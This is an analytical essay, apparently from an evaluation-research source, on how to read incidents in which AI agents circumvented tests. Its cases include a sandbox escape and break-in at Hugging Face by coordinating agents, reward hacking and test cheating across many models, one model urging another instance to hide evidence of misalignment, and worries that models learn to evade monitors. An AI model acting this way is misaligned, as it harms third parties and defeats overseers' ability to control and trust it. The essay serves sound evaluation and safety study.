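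That description is OpenAI's own, however, and the outside investigators' remit did not cover security. Some sceptics suspect that OpenAI gains by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column from July 2026, replies that any such gain can hardly outweigh the damage of having models that the company can't control. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before anyone had connected it to OpenAI, so the evidence that it happened does not depend on OpenAI's account. Only the quality of the defences is in doubt, and the agents had begun with credentials that users had left exposed.

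On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a later model that had no part in the Hugging Face attack. It based this on its evaluations and experts' assessments of Astra. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

A weaker version of step 3 does not depend on how any threshold is worded. Platformer argues that a model that can escape its sandbox could eventually copy out its own weights and set itself up elsewhere on the internet. But autonomous replication also requires other abilities. The July attack raises the estimate of models' ability to escape, and how much it should raise estimates of those other abilities depends on how much they overlap with the skills needed to escape.

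### Ability shown with the safeguards off

The July incident showed what OpenAI's models can do without the protections that accompany its public products, which OpenAI had switched off. This doesn't weaken a claim about ability, because a classifier can block an attack but adds none of the skill that the attack takes. OpenAI wanted the results to reflect the models' "true capabilities", and a developer who accepts the scores from such a test can hardly reject an intrusion during it as evidence of ability. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares people who blame the incident on engineering failures to townspeople who say that of course dragons will burn down the town if nobody chains them properly.

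Such an ability also counts under OpenAI's own rules. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model with a Critical capability while the model is still in development, "irrespective of deployment plans". OpenAI never meant to release the research model in the July attack.

Some features of the July runs did make the models more capable, though. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and gave some agents reasoning budgets far larger than its public products allow. The attack is therefore a poor guide to what a customer could get from GPT-5.6 Sol in an ordinary session, even with the filters off. OpenAI expects many other developers' models to reach comparable capabilities soon, including open-source ones, and whoever runs those can leave out the safeguards and set the reasoning budget as high as they can afford.

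### How far the estimate should rise

How much anyone should learn from the attack depends on what they believed before it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) describes it as the warning defenders had feared. Toner writes that AI developers had long expected such an incident, and that this was an open secret among them. METR had already judged that in February and March, AI companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for some form of rogue deployment. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the hack was new, and that the better question is why people took notice this time.

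Bayes' rule gives the same result. If the attack favours "able" over "not able" by 50 to 1, somebody who already thought it 90% likely that agents could do this moves to 99.8%, while somebody who thought it 10% likely moves to about 85%. The second person's estimate changes far more, and anyone who had taken a score of zero out of 198 on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks as a measure of the models' ability probably started with a similarly low estimate.

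## The view that it shows what a model tends to do, not what it can do

Someone who already thought it 90% likely that agents could break into a company learned very little about their ability from the July attack. That person may still have been surprised that the agents did it, since no human had asked them to and their instructions ruled it out. People who hold the second view think this unexpected behaviour is what matters about the attack. Developers already measure hacking skill directly, using tasks built for the purpose with the filters switched off. An agent that circumvents a test uses the same skill, and the only new fact is that it did so where nobody wanted it to. On this view, the incident belongs in an assessment of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers and users intend, and the capability estimate from the planned tests need not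 change.

Outside researchers who commented on UK AISI's incident also focused on human decisions and the agents' choices rather than on skill. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, quotes Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Mitchell thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that studies scheming by AI systems, was more struck that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised when those routes looked useful. Hobbhahn suspects that the habit is hard to remove, because several developers' models have it despite multibillion-dollar incentives to get rid of it.

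Anthropic has perhaps the best evidence that the tendency can change while the skill stays the same. It built a simulated hacking challenge, modelled on its own incidents, whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, roughly 30%. It is hard to believe that the newer models had become that much worse at hacking. Anthropic tentatively suggests that changes in training made them less prone to the biased reasoning it had found in Mythos 5. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do on the real internet.

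### The AI Security Institute's study

A study that UK AISI published in July 2026 provides the most direct evidence of how often models cheat in cybersecurity tests. Each capture-the-flag task had a defined scope and rules, and nobody prompted the models to cheat. A language-model monitor read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and flagged any attempt to cheat. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many it missed. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

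All five models tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 for each model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
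| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could move each rate by about three percentage points either way, even if the runs were independent. The differences among OpenAI's three models may therefore be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real.

UK AISI found no clear trend between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat. This suggests that attempts to cheat are not mainly a sign of skill, because more capable models would otherwise have tried more often. The institute concluded that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influence how often it cheats.

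This supports the second view, but less than it might seem to, because the monitor counted attempts. A failed shortcut adds as much to the rate as a successful one, and a web search for the answer adds as much as an attack on the machine that hosts the test. The models also favoured different methods. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models got around the sandbox's restrictions. Models could therefore become much more skilled at these attempts without the rate changing. UK AISI warns that more capable models may find shortcuts that are harder to detect and do more damage, even if they cheat no more often.

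It is also hard to establish that a model chose to break a rule, as the second view supposes. When UK AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they called their cheating wrong less than half the time. Often they described the action accurately but said it was allowed. The institute thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

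The models' written reasoning is not much better evidence of choice. Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and it wrote none for 87% of the actions that counted as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol usually wrote some, but in 40% of cases it gave no sign that the action was unauthorised. In one run, Sol wrote about whether a step would violate the rules, and then took a different prohibited step. A run like that is good evidence of a choice, but for many of the others it is safest to say only that the model tends to act this way, however it interpreted the rules.

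### Two broader comparisons

Agents are expected to attack things in cybersecurity tests, so these tests may be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, including mathematical research, creative writing, protein design and board games. Most of its tasks make it clear that the user expects honest work, but also contain a planted clue that leads to a way of cheating. For example, an agent has to use what it can see in a photograph to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the clue is cheating only if it tries to read the file.

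The overall rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Each is the average of ten category scores, one of which measures how far an agent shifts its forecasts to please the user rather than how often it cheats. In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using the file would misrepresent its own abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file with its next command.

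Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tracker reports the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one failure, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds the figures for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, which both studies tested.

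| | Phan and colleagues | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten kinds of work, mostly with planted clues | 25 scenarios of ordinary work |
| Lowest rate | 11.2% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Highest rate | 77.9% (Grok 4.7) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 77.9% | 50.9% |

Both tests put Opus 5.5 far below the other two models they share, so they are probably measuring a real difference between the models. But the scores depend heavily on the test. Even within CheatBench, GPT-6 Sol never cheated at software engineering and always cheated at creative writing. Phan and colleagues found that cheating fell sharply when they changed one sentence of a chess task. The original asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and the new version asked them to show their ability against other players.

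The software around the model, the harness, can matter just as much. When Phan and colleagues moved Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from its developer's harness to a general one, its average rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed. It therefore makes little sense to describe a model's propensity to cheat with a single number. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planted.

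A more serious problem for the second view is that the rate of cheating partly measures skill. An agent has to find an opening before it can take one:

P(cheats) = P(finds the opening) × P(takes it | found it)

An agent that finds 30% of the openings to cheat and takes half of those will cheat in 15% of runs. A more skilled agent that finds 90% and also takes half will cheat in 45%, although it is no less honest. Phan and colleagues compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three current ones on matched tasks. The older models cheated less, partly because they found fewer of the planted clues. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, so skill explains only part of the difference.

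This doesn't contradict UK AISI's finding of no trend. The institute compared five models of fairly similar ability, and differences in how well models find openings may only show up across a wider range of ability. The older models didn't reliably avoid cheating either. GPT-5 cheated on 95% of the photograph tasks but only 5% of the protein designs.

### What a hundredfold drop leaves of the ability

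OpenAI found on ExploitGym that ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could cut the rate of break-ins more than a hundredfold, the largest change in propensity from a change of set-up.

The behaviour nearly vanished, but neither standing instructions nor a harness alters a model's weights, so the model still had whatever it had learned about breaking into systems. This makes it the clearest case for the second view. It also means the drop is not very reassuring, because anyone who can run the model in a different harness, such as the developer's own researchers or a thief who has stolen the weights, can undo the improvement without any training.

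Even the safer production set-up could lead to break-ins over many runs. If the research set-up produced a break-in once in 100 runs, the production set-up would produce one in 10,000, or about 100 in a million runs of such tasks. Few customers set their agents tasks like ExploitGym's, so the real number should be far lower, though still above zero.

The drop may not be due only to a change in propensity, because a production harness can also give an agent fewer tools or less time, making it less able to break in. An evaluator could separate ability from propensity by ordering the model to break in under each set-up. If it succeeded equally often in both, the whole drop would be due to propensity.

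Instructions alone have had a smaller effect in other tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt. The strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions increased cheating in four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure. Looking up an answer is the less harmful of the two, so a falling rate of cheating does not necessarily mean progress.

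Training can also increase the tendency. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to its research model and found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, had become more common as the run went on, and that the training process had then reinforced it. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in July. This supports the idea that the attack was a failure of alignment. But a model that earns rewards for probing networks probably also gets better at it, in which case the same training raised both propensity and capability.

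### Why METR found open cheating partly reassuring

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol complicates the view that frequent cheating is bad news about a model's alignment. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness, so often that its estimate of the model's ability depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. The model also concealed misbehaviour, but METR found it reassuring that these tendencies were so easy to see.

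METR reasons that a developer able to catch and report cheating would probably also catch worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to be aligned. It credits OpenAI for monitoring its internal use of models extensively, telling METR about the incidents it found, and not training models to keep their written reasoning clean, since such training would pressure them to hide their intentions.

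The July attack exposed a gap in this argument. Without OpenAI's usual monitors, hundreds of agents worked together for days before anyone at the company understood what was happening. Overt misbehaviour is reassuring only when someone is watching for it, though it still helps investigators afterwards.

METR warned that if the next models show far fewer bad tendencies, it could become more worried about catastrophic misalignment, because the models may have learned to evade detection. It already had some grounds for concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reported cases in which the model tried to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, and METR itself saw the model reason a good deal about its evaluation environment.

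Gray Swan's figures for OpenAI's newest models, 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, are the kind of result METR had in mind. OpenAI may have largely trained the habit away, or the models may have learned to recognise such tests and behave well in them. Rates this low are about equally likely under both explanations, so we can't tell from them which is true.

Phan and colleagues have one piece of evidence against the more worrying explanation. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated no less in those runs than in others. But this covers only the agents that stated their suspicion, and a model that had learned to hide its intentions might not say so. METR thinks an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

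METR focused this evaluation on capability rather than alignment because it thinks current models' limited abilities do more than their alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control. It expects alignment to matter more as models become more capable.

### What the incident rates predict

It is tempting to treat the published incident counts as propensities and work out how soon the next case will come. UK AISI found unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one case in ten further runs would be

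1 − (1 − 10/122)^10 ≈ 57%

Anthropic first found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, which is about one in 23,500. The same formula gives

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^10,000 ≈ 35%

for at least one case in 10,000 runs. The arithmetic is right, but neither figure transfers to another set of runs.

First, the runs did not all offer the same opportunity to go out of bounds. Even the UK figure of 57% combines runs from seven models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. Ten runs at Mythos 5's rate would give a 90% chance of at least one case, and ten at Sol's rate about 25%, so the 57% is not an estimate for any one model. An evaluator who corrects the institute's faulty prompts and restricts internet access should also expect a different rate from the same models.

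The problem with Anthropic's denominator is that it counts all 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but few of those can have had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company. That coincidence led to four of the six break-ins. If those four count as one event, there were three events in total, and the chance of another in 10,000 runs falls from 35% to about 19%.

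After the later search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking, Anthropic had found seven runs in four incidents. Dividing seven by that total gives about a 0.015% chance of seeing at least one such run in 10,000. The gap between 0.015% and 35% comes almost entirely from which transcripts are counted, not from Claude's behaviour.

The formula also assumes that one agent's behaviour has no effect on another's. But agents in the UK tests reused what an earlier agent had left behind, and METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents on one message board.

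Suppose an evaluator does ten batches of ten runs. In one batch, an agent leaves instructions where the others can find them, and all ten agents break out. In the other nine batches, none do. The average rate is 10%, from which the formula predicts at least one break-out in 65% of batches. In fact only 10% of batches have a break-out, but when one happens the evaluator has ten agents loose instead of one. Communication can also raise the average rate, as it appears to have done in July. The agents that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI had launched, but more than 90% of those active on the board once the attack was under way.

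### Whether a rare tendency still reveals an ability

Supporters of the demonstration view object that an agent that breaks into a company even once in 100,000 runs must be able to do so, whatever it usually does. That is correct, but supporters of the second view can still dispute how much the rare success adds to what evaluators already knew.

A successful circumvention needs an opportunity, an attempt and enough skill:

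P(incident) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

The last factor is the ability. None of the three factors can be greater than 1, so each must be at least as large as the incident rate. For Anthropic's six runs, that minimum is about 0.004%, which is almost no help in estimating how often Claude would succeed if it tried. To find that out, somebody has to count the failed attempts too, or run a planned test that tells the model to break in and measures how often it does. When a planned test covers an ability properly, the test is the better measure, and the second view is right to prefer it.

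Anthropic's incidents fit this description well. Claude got into the three organisations' systems through weak passwords and similar flaws. Anthropic was already testing its models on benchmarks that require finding new vulnerabilities, which is much harder. The break-ins therefore gave the company little reason to raise its estimate of Claude's hacking skill, but good reason to worry about Claude's judgement.

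UK AISI's longest case fits this view less well. The institute was measuring how well agents attack simulated networks, but an agent tried to invent several identities and put pressure on a real person. The attempt failed, but it still showed a skill that the test was not built to measure.

The second view fails for the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym measures whether an agent working alone can exploit a weakness specified in the task. The agents in July chose their own targets, found unknown flaws in working systems and combined what they learned. A high score on the benchmark would have made each of those steps more believable, but it would not have measured whether agents could combine them. On the tasks that most of the agents were working on, the recorded score was zero. The agents' choice to attack gave new information about their alignment, but the attack's success also showed what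 a group of them could do, which OpenAI's planned tests had not shown.

Even if an incident belongs in the alignment assessment, that assessment may not predict it either. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the exercise's scope, but it has since added one.

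## The view that it mainly shows a faulty test

People who hold the third view think that most circumventions result from accidental flaws in the test. When evaluators investigate, they often find that the task was impossible, that somebody had left a boundary open, or that the instructions never ruled out the shortcut. OpenAI and UK AISI had accidentally set tasks with no permitted solution before Anthropic wrote one on purpose to see what a stuck model would do. On this view, a circumvention is evidence more about the test than about the model, so the evaluator should discard the result or score it as a failure, and then repair the test.

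Several security experts held this view in August 2026. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argued that when safety testing relies entirely on the test environment, "the environment itself becomes the vulnerability, not the model". Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, saw "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Robert Costello of Merlin Group said he would expect the leading AI companies to set the standard for designing systems that allow for human error.

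The criticism fits Anthropic's tests best, because a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open. It fits OpenAI's sandbox less well, because OpenAI had tested and validated it, and the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws. But OpenAI's evaluation was faulty in another way, since many of its tasks probably had no solution.

### Tasks that nobody could solve

The developers of ExploitGym built its tasks from real weaknesses in real software. Some weaknesses let an attacker crash a program but not take control of it, so an agent told to take control through one of them has an impossible task. The developers did not intend to include impossible tasks, but it isn't always easy to tell which weaknesses can be used to take control. According to abstatisticalconsulting's *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, their estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible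 applies when the programs' normal security protections are switched off. If OpenAI ran the harder version, with the protections on, the share was probably higher.

The 198 tasks, out of 898, that OpenAI's models had never solved supplied 93% of those discussed on the agents' message board. A task from the unsolved set was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

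Part of this gap is unsurprising, because an agent that has solved its task has no reason to look for help. But Wijk and colleagues also concluded that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat the scorer. The agent that started the main message board had such a task, and its first message was a request for help. The subject of the tasks added to the problem, because the targets were existing software packages and agents often thought of downloading other versions or looking for instructions online. This led them to the internal software service, where they found one another.

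If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, as the developers estimate, then about 270 to 360 of them should be unsolved, but OpenAI counted only 198. The estimate may be too high. Or earlier models may have obtained some flags by a method that the task ruled out, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted because it checked only the flag. In that case, the test was already overstating the models' skill well before July.

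UK AISI's misconfigured task is a clearer example, because the institute knows that nobody could have solved it. The run couldn't measure the intended skill, but it did show the model trying to get into the institute's own infrastructure. UK AISI has since strengthened its systems, which would make little sense if the run had been evidence only of a configuration error.

Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation either. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards "more transgressive" methods, but in its July incident some agents went out of bounds on tasks they had the means to solve properly.

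An experiment with older models tested whether agents cheat more when honest work is harder but still possible. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, and most also offered the kind of shortcuts that evaluators carelessly leave in tests. Thaman then made the honest work harder, with more data and tighter time limits, while leaving the shortcuts unchanged. The rate of cheating rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. Chance could easily explain a rise as small as Opus's, but not a rise in all 13 models. Agents cheat more when honest work is harder, and an impossible task is the extreme case of this.

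The third view is difficult to put into practice because evaluators who want to know the most a model can do have to set tasks near or beyond that limit, and often can't tell in advance which ones are impossible. If they removed every task that no model had solved, they would also remove the tasks that would first distinguish a more capable model.

### Giving agents a way to report the fault

OpenAI calls this problem "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Its agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some of them took greater risks the longer they reasoned. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had faced a similar problem in January, when it tried and failed to abort its task and then broke into outside systems. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that reward a model during training for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

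Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a remedy that needs no training. The study used nine programming problems whose checkers had known faults: they rejected valid solutions or relied on wrong test data. Eight models attempted each problem five times per condition, for a total of 360 runs in each. In some conditions the agent had a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority. In some it had a written policy that prohibited editing the test files or writing expected answers directly into the code. A run counted as reward hacking if the agent did either.

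| What the agent had | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither tool nor policy | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped cheating, and all the remaining cheating came from two Gemini models. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, against 50.6%), so they were not simply using the tool to give up. Of their 154 reports, 153 identified the real fault.

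These results support the third view, as does Gomez's comparison on nine problems with sound checkers, where cheating almost disappeared. Much of what evaluators record as cheating may be an agent's response to a broken test that offers no better option. The agents often knew that something was wrong. They raised a concern about the test in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all 1,800 runs, but did so in the submitted answer in only 12%, although nothing prevented them.

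The size of the effect is less certain. All nine problems came from one benchmark, and the rate of cheating on them ranged from 2.5% to 77.5% before Gomez changed anything. Gomez also selected models that already cheated fairly often. The prompts that introduced the tool told agents that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and that sentence may account for part of the tool's effect. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more than before when given the tool alone, and also when given the policy alone.

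These problems also differ from ExploitGym's. Gomez's agents could write a correct program and report that the checker had wrongly rejected it, but an agent with an impossible task has no correct work to submit, so reporting the fault means accepting a failure.

Gomez suggests that a report could have helped in July, because the agents kept attacking Hugging Face under a false belief about the scorer that a human reader could have corrected. But correcting it truthfully would have meant telling the agents that OpenAI's scorer would accept the flags they had already obtained by cheating. The right response to such a report would have been to stop the run.

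### Rules left unsaid and shortcuts left open

CAISI found more ordinary faults when it reviewed its old logs. Hamin and Edelman report that 0.3% of the logs on Cybench contained a success due to cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.1% contained a success from a looked-up solution and 0.2% contained one from a submission that gamed the scorer. These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

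The rate was much higher, 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. In this benchmark, an agent must exploit a known vulnerability to produce a specified effect on a server. Sometimes the effect was to make the server stop responding, and models as old as GPT-4o did this by overwhelming the server instead of exploiting the vulnerability. The scorer recorded a success because the server was unresponsive. CAISI found several models using loopholes on the same few tasks, which suggests that the tasks were more at fault than any one model.

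The instructions were also partly at fault. CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had never told agents on Cybench not to look up flags or walkthroughs, or agents on CVE-Bench that they had to use the specified vulnerability. It had also banned looking up any additional information about a vulnerability, which was too broad because human researchers would often download the software's source code to study it. CAISI has since rewritten the rules to allow this, and to warn agents that they will fail if they achieve the required effect without using the specified vulnerability.

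Unclear rules make comparisons between models unfair, because a model that respects the evaluator's unstated intentions scores lower than one that doesn't. They also weaken any conclusion about a model's character, because an agent that looks up an answer when nobody has forbidden it may not have broken any rule it could have known about.

This defence doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents' instructions ruled out every method except the specified one. Wijk and colleagues also searched a small sample of transcripts for agents that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none.

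CVE-Bench's developers have repaired the loopholes they knew of. Their standard, which ddkang states in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, is that an agent should be given a success "if and only if it successfully completes a task". Such repairs can work very well. When Thaman restricted access to files, protected the scoring software and checked each step of the work, the rate of cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The difference is a fair estimate of how much cheating ordinary carelessness allows, because Thaman had based the original set-up on common practice and added no extra weaknesses.

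The repairs also showed that cheating could hide an ability to do the task honestly. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records. It found a folder meant for the scorer that contained the answers, and copied them. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 did the search honestly and succeeded. Across all the tasks, the success rate barely changed after the repairs, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Some of the cheating had never earned a pass, because Thaman's scorer recomputed the results, but the small change still suggests that many agents that took a shortcut could have succeeded without it. Scoring every shortcut as a failure may therefore understate what agents can do.

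### Three scores for one model

CAISI advises evaluators to discard runs with cheating if they are rare, and to score them automatically as failures if they are common. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much that choice can affect the results.

METR was measuring the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The method starts with how long skilled people take over each task. METR then fits a curve to the model's results, roughly of the form

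P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. Sol cheated so often that METR got three very different values of h from the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
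| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is accurate if the agent could not have completed the task honestly but underestimates its ability if it could have. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, an estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and below Claude Mythos. Some of that gap may be real, but some may only reflect how often Sol took shortcuts on tasks it could have done honestly.

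Counting cheating as success, on the other hand, overstates what the model can do. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer, and passing that way is no evidence that it could have written the program. The method can also turn the time horizon into an extrapolation, because if a model passes nearly all of the longest tasks, the fitted curve doesn't fall to one half anywhere in the range that the tasks cover. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* points out. A figure of 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks, is far outside the range of the tasks.

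Dropping the runs in which an agent cheated is fair only if cheating is unrelated to whether the agent could have succeeded. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It does the work twice, and the other eight times it gets stuck and cheats. Dropping the cheating runs leaves two successes out of two, even though the agent can do the task only one time in five. Dropping Sol's cheating runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval runs up to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

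The choice of scoring method changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. None of the confidence intervals covers that uncertainty, because each is calculated for a single method. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It added that its own prompts and the wording of the tasks may have influenced how often the model cheated.

The third view is therefore right on the narrow question of Sol's skill at long software tasks, because the test had stopped measuring that skill. METR still had to assess the danger, and it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. So an evaluator who discards an independent test may have to depend on results supplied by the developer.

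### Recording two results for each run

All three of METR's treatments produce one result for each run, which causes most of the trouble. An evaluator could instead record two results. In a made-up suite of ten bug-repair tasks, for example, the evaluator would record whether the agent repaired each bug and, separately, whether it got past any barrier.

| Task | What the agent did | Repairing bugs | Getting past barriers |
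|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Repaired the bug | Success | Did not try |
| 5–7 | Tried to repair it and gave up | Failure | Did not try |
| 8 | Copied a repair from a public website | Unknown | Met no barrier |
| 9 | Edited an unprotected scorer; the bug had no possible repair | Void | Met no barrier |
| 10 | Defeated a permission limit and copied the answer | Unknown | Success |

If the evaluator records only one result per run, the agent scores 40% when cheating counts as failure, 57% when tasks 8 to 10 are dropped, and 70% when cheating counts as success. The separate records give a more accurate estimate. Task 9 was impossible, so the evaluator excludes it. The agent fixed four of the other nine bugs and might have been able to fix two more, which puts its skill on this suite between 44% and 67%. The evaluator can narrow this range by rerunning tasks 8 and 10 with the shortcuts closed, as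 Thaman did with o3.

In task 10 the agent failed to show the skill the test was built to measure, but it did bypass a security control. Suppose a second agent also repairs the first four bugs but gives up on the other six. If the evaluator scores cheating as failure and records nothing else, both agents get 40% and look equally able. Someone deciding how strong the next test's sandbox should be would want to know that one of them has already defeated a permission limit.

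The last column should also include failed attempts. The entry for UK AISI's misconfigured task would mark it void as a test of the intended skill and list a failed attempt on the institute's infrastructure in the last column. The column is not a score, because the agents met barriers only by chance. An agent with a blank record may have had no opportunity to circumvent a barrier, or no inclination to do so.

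Evaluators already do parts of this. Thaman's benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, so a run can be scored as both correct and dishonest. METR reported Sol's cheating alongside the three estimates. UK AISI has people read the transcripts behind all its published capability results to check that cheating has not inflated them. Reading them takes time, and the institute warns that pressure to test new models quickly could make it difficult.

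### Real systems are misconfigured too

People who see circumvention as a dangerous ability answer the third view by pointing out that companies also forget to close connections, leave passwords where others can find them and fail to write down their rules. Human intruders depend on such mistakes. An agent that can find and use a mistake in a test, they argue, could do the same to an organisation that makes one.

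The reply works well for the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's impossible tasks help to explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not how they got in. They used exposed credentials belonging to real users and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, which would have existed even if every task in the benchmark had been solvable. Anthropic's case is similar, though less impressive. The open connection was a fault in the test, but the weak passwords that Claude got past belonged to real organisations.

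Circumventing a test is weaker evidence of a dangerous capability when the shortcut exists only because someone is running a test. An agent that copies from a folder of correct answers has shown little about whether it could break into a company, because companies don't keep such folders. CVE-Bench falls in between. Overwhelming a server is a real form of attack, but it takes far less skill than exploiting a vulnerability and gives the attacker no access to the data inside.

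How much an evaluator loses by discarding such a run also depends on what other tests have shown. Abstatisticalconsulting, who had studied ExploitGym closely, argues that the attack on Hugging Face needed no more hacking skill than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already known to have. A reader who agrees could ignore the July runs and still have a reasonable estimate of what a leading model can do, as long as they knew of other results besides the 198 zeros.

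Varadarajan's point about the environment is sound advice on what to repair. UK AISI drew a similar lesson from its own incident. It now checks that its tasks can be solved by the intended route, and it holds that containment should not rely on the model to respect its boundaries. Evaluators can follow this advice and still keep the run. They can close the opening and repeat the task to measure the intended skill, then recreate the opening in a secure copy of the environment and tell the agent to use it. The number of successful attempts would show whether the original circumvention took skill or luck.

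## Whether success at shortcuts carries over to escape, security bypass and replication

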